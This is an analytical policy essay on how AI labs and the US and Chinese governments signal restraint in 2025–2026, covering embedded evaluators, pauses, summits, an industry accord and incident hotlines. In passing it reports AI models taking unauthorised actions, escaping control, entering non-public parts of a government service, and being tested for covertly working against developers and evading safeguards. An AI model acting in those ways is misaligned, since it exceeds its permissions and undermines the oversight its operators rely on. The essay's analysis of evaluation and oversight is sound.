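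Anthropic had also paused some training for several weeks over the summer after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Neither company was obviously responding to the other, since each was dealing with its own accident. A pause after an accident is also weak evidence of good intentions, because even an opportunist would want to repair a model that had just escaped control. The November delay is better evidence because fewer opportunists would stop when nothing had gone wrong.

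Coverage in the following days reported no rival slowing down in response, and Rojas noted that OpenAI and Google had kept up frequent model updates. Five days is too short to tell whether any rival did slow down, and a competitor that quietly postponed a training run would be as hard to spot as Anthropic.

SiliconANGLE reports that Altman has also said many people are so nervous about the risks that they think "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety", a remark it took to be aimed at Amodei. This fits neither of Jervis's models. On this view, the rival's fear is genuine and is itself the danger, because frightened people will seize control to protect everyone. Further proof of Amodei's sincerity would not reassure someone who holds this view, and might make things worse.

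Beijing had reason to see the November measures much as its newspapers had seen the September essay. Amodei again asked Washington to maintain export controls and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he applauded the new incident hotline between the two countries. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's June proposal had emphasised that the suggested pause was conditional on laboratories in several countries stopping together, and had placed the proposal in a long-term strategy covering defence work, cybersecurity and policy advocacy. The November delay answers the objection about conditions, since Anthropic acted alone. But readers who suspect such a strategy could see the six-week delay as part of it too.

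### What an evaluator inside the company can confirm

People inside Anthropic know the answer to Archimedes' question about the planned gap. An embedded evaluator could check the training schedule from October to see whether a run had really moved.

Evaluators used to test a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this is not enough because a model can do damage while only the company is using it, much of the risk depends on how the company monitors its models, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Testing shortly before release could not have caught the fault behind the Hugging Face attack, because that fault arose much earlier in development.

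Apollo Research, which carries out embedded evaluations, proposes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

Anthropic began to keep its promise in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. SecureBio and Accenture were also at work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings.

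METR's main report appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that between 12 August and 29 October, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It had started a month before Amodei's public promise, so the promise seems partly to have described work already under way.

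METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so a rival could not check much of this. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster.

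That is a reasonable thing for Anthropic to want, but it hides the evidence from rivals in particular. Rivals also got the less useful part of the information, since METR had measured Anthropic's speed rather than its restraint. METR's work ended before the November delay began, so the report cannot show whether that delay was real.

Access did let METR correct the public record. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. A competitor with only the public text would have underestimated how close Anthropic thought it was to a factor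 of two.

METR has been willing to criticize its host, Anthropic, in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

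How much a rival should learn from an evaluator depends on whether it thinks the evaluator would report a problem. Suppose that an honest evaluator would clear 80% of security-seekers and 20% of opportunists, while a tame one would clear everybody. A rival that starts with a 0.5 probability that it is facing a security-seeker should raise that to 0.80 after a clean report if it is certain that the evaluator is honest. If it thinks there is an even chance that the evaluator is tame, it should rise only to 0.60, and if it gives honesty a 20% chance, only to 0.53. Only the rival that is certain of the evaluator's honesty passes the 2/3 threshold.

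OpenAI can judge METR's honesty well because METR is going to work on OpenAI's models too. A Chinese ministry sees an American nonprofit that worked inside an American company and published its conclusions without most of the evidence. METR's criticisms of Anthropic should raise the ministry's estimate of METR's honesty somewhat. But even if the ministry believed every word, it would have learned about only one company, and it fears the whole American industry.

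### How far OpenAI followed

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic on evaluators. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mostly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

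Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the point or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which is useful because repeated refusals would be informative.

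Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the terms gave them less access than an employee has. Assessors get what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can look around and notice things. He also observed that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has also signed, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He feared the company was quietly retreating from that pledge.

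Of everything Anthropic has done since September, this comes closest to a sacrifice that a competitor then matched, though OpenAI did so only partly and two months later. The Accord makes it poor evidence that Anthropic influenced OpenAI, because OpenAI might instead have been following a commitment to the White House that it would have made anyway. Its own runaway models had also given it a reason to want outside help.

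### Mythos Preview: a model for some

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, which was an installment cost. It recovered some of this through its reputation, and perhaps through partners getting used to the model.

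Finding a software flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to repair it or to attack it. Until somebody issues a repair, a list of flaws serves either purpose. A foreign intelligence officer who assumed the best about Anthropic would still have to consider that American organisations could now draw up such lists and his own country could not. This is an ordinary security dilemma, like the one over the British fleet. Repairs to widely used software protect people in every country, including his, but only once those people install them.

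Amodei cited the dangers of Mythos in an essay in June, according to SiliconANGLE. This drew more attention to the model's power, and a rival inclined to read such signals as deterrence could take the warning as an advertisement of that power.

By Rojas's account, Mythos 5.2 had become one of Anthropic's newest publicly available models by 9 November, seven months after the Preview. This fits either reading, since a security-seeker would have used the time to build safeguards and let its partners make repairs, while an opportunist would have benefited from the head start and then sold the product. Three weeks later Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models because its misuse filters needed work. A sceptic might ask why the filters had been good enough for Mythos 5.2. The likely answer is that stronger models need stronger filters, and an embedded evaluator could check whether that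 is true.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: restraint that outsiders can test

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried a different form of restraint in October 2026. The Next Web reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model to limit misuse, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot then published the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test and check the 81% score without having to trust Moonshot or an evaluator.

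The 90.5% figure measures what the company gave up, but outsiders cannot check it from the published model. The open weights let them test how well the model hacks, and so how dangerous it is, but not how well it would have hacked had the company not held back. For that, they must rely on the company's word or on whatever they can infer from gaps in the model's knowledge.

If the figures are right, Moonshot gave up ability that it cannot recover in the model it has already published, though it could still keep an unfiltered version for itself. The restraint is also less durable than it appears, since someone else could take the weights and train the missing skills back in.

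Officials can reasonably disagree about how much Moonshot conceded. It gave up 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the share of tasks the model fails from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still scored 81%, compared with 33% for the previous one. An American official who compares those two models sees a Chinese company releasing a far more capable hacking tool to the whole world, while one who compares the released model with the one Moonshot could have released sees a company weakening its own product to protect other people. Neither is mistaken, but they use different baselines, and hawks and doves will probably choose differently.

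### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release rigorously and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

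Anthropic's policy, as revised in 2026, commits it only to matching competitors unless it has a lead. If it does, it should delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses the lead. In November, Amodei added a promise that does not mention rivals, writing that if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Only Anthropic can know what it believes, so competitors cannot tell when that promise applies.

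These clauses are poor evidence of a company's intentions but more useful for predicting what it will do. A company loses less credibility by admitting in advance that it will race if its rivals do than by promising unconditionally not to race and then breaking the promise. A conditional policy also gives rivals a reason to be careful, since their carelessness would make the company a more dangerous competitor.

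Under OpenAI's version, two careful companies could not drag down each other's standards, because neither may set its own below the other's. A careless third company could still pull both down to just above its own level. A simple matching rule would let a company drop all the way to its competitor's level.

Mistakes are the larger danger. If two companies each have a clause of this kind, and each has a 5% chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has relaxed, there is a 71% chance that at least one will make the mistake within a year. The other then has a real reason to relax as well. If the monthly chance of error is 1%, the figure falls to 21%. This risk is the argument for OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation, and for evaluators, whose published conclusions could show a competitor that it has no grounds to relax. Redactions make those conclusions less useful for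 this purpose too.

These clauses therefore reassure a rival that is holding back and can prove it, but serve as a warning to everyone else. An open-weight developer would find it hard to get that reassurance. Moonshot, for example, cannot monitor or filter what people do with Kimi K3.1 Pro on their own computers. An American company that judged the model highly capable at hacking could decide that a competitor had released it without comparable safeguards, and cite it as a reason to relax its own, even though Moonshot had deliberately weakened the model.

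## Government responses: capability announcements, summits and agreements

Rivals can observe little when a company pauses development, but anybody could test DeepSeek's R1 after the Chinese company published the model's weights on 20 January 2025. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek reported that R1 did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, and DeepSeek charged less than a twentieth of o1's price.

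DeepSeek's claim about cost caused the most alarm. Its technical report on V3, the model from which it built R1, put the final training run at about $5.6 million. That figure covered 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the price of buying chips. Many people nevertheless took it as the full cost of catching up with OpenAI. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion.

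Americans mostly interpreted the release of DeepSeek's R1 in line with views they already held. Trump called it a wake-up call but also said that cheaper AI would be good for American companies. Howard Lutnick, his nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that Chinese firms had got around the chip controls and that this had to end. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months old, and that the controls mattered more than ever. DeepSeek said it had used the H800, a chip that Nvidia could legally sell in China until late 2023, so R1 was partly evidence about a loophole that Washington had already closed.

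### What Washington did after R1

Several American measures followed R1 within a year, but R1 did not cause all of them.

| Measure | Date in 2025 | Part that R1 played | Reading of China it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, a private plan for $500 billion of data centres, announced at the White House | 21 January | None; construction had begun in 2024 | None |
| Order for an AI Action Plan | 23 January | Little or none | Deterrence |
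| Bans on DeepSeek's app on government devices | From late January | Decisive | None; the bans protect data |
| Licence requirement for selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China | April | Substantial, though Biden's officials had considered it | Deterrence |
| AI Action Plan | July | Some, on open models | Deterrence |
| Permission to sell China the H20, then the stronger H200 | July and December | Unclear | Neither |

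Trump ordered an Action Plan three days after R1's release but four days before the stock market reacted. He had already promised during his campaign to scrap Biden's AI policy, so the order was probably not a response to R1. It gave officials 180 days, and they published the plan on schedule. The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." China could not satisfy that aim by showing restraint. A government might adopt it out of greed, or out of fear if it would feel safe only with a large lead. The plan also supported American open-weight models, and R1 probably had some influence on that decision, since it had just shown how quickly a free Chinese model could spread.

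The best example of R1 changing policy is the licence requirement for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The requirement lasted about three months. At the end of January, the leaders of the House select committee on China cited DeepSeek when they asked the White House to restrict the chip. The government did so in April, and Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed the decision. Lutnick said on television that China was getting America's "fourth best" chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

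Chinese regulators met the reversal with suspicion rather than treating it as a concession. They summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible back doors in the H20, then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. After what Lutnick had said, their suspicion would be hard to call a misperception. In December Trump offered the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the licensed chips were still not moving in September 2026.

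DeepSeek's R1 affected the timing of American policy more than its direction. The argument in Washington was mostly about how the company had built the model and with which chips. Those are questions about capability, and the measures that followed would have made about as much sense whether one thought Beijing was motivated by fear or by greed.

### The Washington summit

Biden's officials met their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but no second round followed before he left office. In April 2026 the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models on an industrial scale and planned punitive measures, according to OECD's *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Theft of U.S. AI Models* (2026). Three weeks later, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Bessent announced that the two countries were negotiating protocols to prevent the misuse of AI in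 cyberattacks, though they signed nothing on that visit. Both governments worried about advanced models reaching people outside government, according to OECD's *US and China Discuss AI Controls to Prevent Cyberattack Risks* (2026).

Officials made more progress in September. American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails in the same weeks. American officials also announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

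The leaders sounded far apart. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes Xi urging AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September while Trump resisted curbs. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Trump saying he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulation, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, reporting "no specific new AI developments". These remarks did not reveal the outcome, which the White House published in a fact sheet on 25 September and China confirmed the next day.

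ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts of the agreement, which are the same in substance but differ in wording. In the American text, the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". In the Chinese text, they agreed to establish an AI Dialogue, would hold the next exchange "in November 2026", and agreed to set up a channel for "AI incidents".

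CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. China's text contains "AI" three times but never "super intelligence." Perhaps Xi had merely not objected to Americans using the term. The difference in wording is trivial, but it let outsiders check an American claim about what Xi had agreed to, and Beijing did not act on that claim for even a day.

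AI ranks seventh of eight items on the full Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), after cooperation against drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The fifth item is a reciprocal cut in tariffs covering $30 billion. Both governments agreed to material concessions on trade, but on AI they offered meetings and a line of communication. Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

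### Three accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific economic summit in Shenzhen. This time the two governments did not issue matching texts on AI.

| Claim | Who made it | In China's published account? |
|---|---|---|
| The two countries need "joint guardrails" | Trump | No |
| AI must always remain under human control | Xi | Yes, as Xi's view |
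| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, on television | No |

Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), notes that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses a slightly different phrase and adds that the leaders discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not define it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump turned down global rules for AI on the same day. He could consistently reject global regulation and still want guardrails with China, but a Chinese official would have had to guess what those guardrails could still include.

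In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The article does not report Trump's answer or mention the September dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November, after returning from China, that Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes him as saying that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Voice of America pointed out that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. Udinmwen (2026),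 in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, added a week later that neither side had explained how it would work.

Bessent may have been reporting success on an item from his own agenda. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that, before the summit, he had listed human authority over consequential decisions among the topics the American side expected to raise, and that China's public summary had not included it. Xi had been saying "under human control" since September. If an American raised military decisions and Xi replied with his usual phrase, Bessent could sincerely have heard an agreement that Xi sincerely did not think he had made. Alternatively, Xi may have agreed in private and not wanted his generals to learn of it from the press.

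The two countries did better in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and both governments published the commitment that humans, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was also easy to make, since neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles. But both governments had endorsed the same words, so either could later quote them to the other. An American who complained that a Chinese drone swarm had broken the Shenzhen understanding could quote only an American television interview.

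Separate accounts remove most of the value of a public commitment, because nobody can embarrass Beijing with a promise it never published. Bessent's statement does bind Washington a little, because he made it on the record, but he was promising what American policy already required. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had called for human judgement over the use of force since 2012. A Chinese officer would learn more from the dispute over Anthropic's refusal to let its models run fully autonomous weapons, which suggested that the Pentagon wanted to keep its options open.

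Separate accounts can still be useful, because a leader who would refuse to sign a joint text may let the other side describe a conversation generously, and officials can then try to turn that description into a text. But for a rival trying to judge intentions, the most informative act that week was probably Washington's tightening of its limits on exports of advanced AI chips, which BigGo Finance reports happened just before the meeting. On a spiral reading, this is the sort of pressure that makes a frightened China work harder on its own chips, while on a deterrence reading, it kept Beijing from concluding that summits would win it concessions.

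### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump's government also sought commitments from US companies. On 29 September, four days after Xi left Washington and two weeks after Trump had called the warnings about AI a hoax, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Musk, Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google attended the meeting.

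The accord commits the companies to four layers of checks on frontier models: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board oversight. Large companies already check their accounts in a similar way. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

The signatories are bound mostly by their reputations. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord as morally binding, with legislation possible later, and Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* points out that it creates no legal rules. The possibility of legislation gives the promise a little more weight, since a company that ignored a voluntary audit would give Congress an argument for a compulsory one. That possibility would also lead an opportunistic company to sign, in the hope that a mild promise would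 prevent a strict law.

The accord appears to have had one practical effect so far. OpenAI cited it in November when it agreed to let in outside evaluators, which Altman had already promised to do.

In August, an account linked to China's state broadcaster demanded proof of common rules. The accord also meets a small part of that demand, because it applies to six companies at once and includes outside audits. But a voluntary pact is not proof, and foreigners will probably learn little from the audits if companies redact them as heavily as Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

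Beijing's reaction to the accord has to be inferred. On 29 September a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to keep up exchanges through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But the spokesperson was talking about the summit's outcome and, given the time difference, almost certainly spoke before the accord was signed.

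The context probably hurt the accord's reception in Beijing. Trump announced it together with support for more data centres, and The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports it alongside his refusal to cooperate with China. A Chinese official who had begun to hope for joint restraint would have seen an American president asking his companies to be careful while winning the AI race. Someone with a spiral reading could still take some comfort, since American companies that have to check their models are less likely to cause an accident that harms China.

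### What the steps cost and what followed

The table compares the steps by what they cost, whether the other side can check them and what happened next.

| Step | Cost to the sender | Can the other side check it? | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| American licence rule for the H20, April 2025 | Lost sales for Nvidia | Yes, from what is on sale | Washington reversed it in July |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Officials' time | Yes, by attending | The leaders discussed AI in November; by 17 November officials had set no separate date for the next session |
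| Incident channel, September 2026 | Almost nothing until someone uses it | Only when someone uses it | Neither side has published its staffing or thresholds |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Audits, which the companies pay for | Partly, if auditors publish | OpenAI signed up outside evaluators |
| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Nothing | No | No explanation of how it would work |
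| Tighter chip limits, November 2026 | Lost sales and some goodwill | Yes | Too early to tell |

The acts that required the most sacrifice from the United States were mainly acts of pressure, while its reassuring acts required almost none. The exception was the permission to sell H20 and H200 chips, but Lutnick's explanation of that decision undermined the reassurance. A Chinese analyst who followed signalling theory, ignoring speeches and weighing only the acts that required sacrifice, would arrive at something close to the deterrence reading of America.

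That inference would be too quick, because a government can restrict chips by publishing a rule, but can show that it has refrained from building something only by letting the other side inspect its laboratories. An American analyst studying Beijing would face a similar problem, since China's steps in these months were also mostly statements and a willingness to attend meetings.

### Whether cheap talks lead to expensive commitments

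Talks require little of governments, but many diplomats would argue that governments need a negotiating partner before they can make a substantial commitment. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two navies have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain such talks when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

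The AI talks of 2026 partly support this view. In May the two governments were only negotiating protocols, and by September they had a dialogue and an agreed channel. Shenzhen is harder to count as a further step, because they have published no common text of the guardrails or the military understanding. A sceptic could say that the two governments announced three times in seven months that they intended to talk.

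The Cold War evidence is similarly mixed. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline may have helped bring about the treaty, but both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the fear it caused on both sides could have led to each independently. The two countries did not agree until 1971, eight years after the hotline agreement, to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon.

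Talks may also replace commitments. A government under domestic pressure to do something about AI can point to a dialogue, and an opportunist can prolong one while it keeps building AI. The test is whether the talks produce commitments that would be inconvenient to break. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would be a modest test, but either side could notice if the other's information turned out to be false.

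### Whether an incident channel needs trust

An incident channel requires much less of governments than a pact to slow down. Two opportunistic governments may each want to win the AI race, but neither wants a war over an accident. Christopher LaRoche, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, worries that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem in June 1967, when Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during an Arab-Israeli war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading for the area were only going to investigate. Neither government had to trust the other's wider aims for this to be useful.

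This danger may already have arisen with AI. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) describes a near-clash between the two countries in September. Slashdot's *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month* (2026), which summarises an opinion piece apparently about the same episode, notes that nobody had independently verified the incident.

Still, a government that had launched a cyberattack could easily use the channel to call it an accident. How credible the message is depends on when it arrives. Suppose Chinese engineers might find an American AI agent inside a power company's network, and Beijing would think an accident and an attack equally likely. Warning Beijing before it had noticed anything would ruin an attack, so an attacker would rarely do it. If the Americans would warn early in 60% of accidents and 5% of attacks, an early warning should raise Beijing's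 estimate that it was an accident from 50% to 92%. If the message comes only after Beijing has complained, the Americans would almost always plead accident, perhaps in 95% of accidents and 90% of attacks, and the estimate should rise only to 51%.

The channel also makes silence stronger evidence of an attack. On the same figures, if Beijing finds the agent first and has heard nothing, its estimate of the probability that this was an accident should fall from 0.5 to about 0.3. Before the channel existed, Beijing could have inferred very little from silence. A channel could therefore make an accident look more like an attack if the American government was unaware of it. This could well happen, because private companies run most of the agents, and an American company would have to tell Washington quickly for Washington to tell Beijing in time.

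During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. It is unclear whether this would have warranted a call if the service had been Chinese, because neither the American nor the Chinese government has said publicly what counts as an incident, who answers, or what should happen afterwards. The two names add to the uncertainty, since an American official might think an "SI incident" must involve a very advanced system, while a Chinese counterpart might expect to hear about any serious AI failure.

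A stronger objection is that China may not answer a call. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* lists past cases. Calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China left the defence ministries' telephone link unused during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the balloon episode of 2023. That link also requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is far too slow for a fault that spreads between computers in minutes. After Pelosi's visit, China suspended even the maritime talks that Godek and Elmgren recommend as a model, and did not resume them until 2024.

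A government that leaves a hotline call unanswered is not necessarily an opportunist. Beijing has tended to cut off communication to show displeasure, whereas Washington has wanted it most when relations are worst. A Chinese official might also reason that a reliable hotline would encourage the US military to take more risks with its ships and aircraft near China. A 2024 Lawfare article argued that an AI hotline could build a shared habit of using such lines, so that a crisis would not be the first time anyone tried. Technicians who exchange reports about minor faults every month have less reason to wait for a political decision before they reply.

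Either government could run an early, low-stakes test of the September agreement by reporting a small, embarrassing incident before the other found out about it. The reporting government would lose some pride and perhaps some security, the other could check the report against its own logs, and a prompt reply would show that someone was there to answer.
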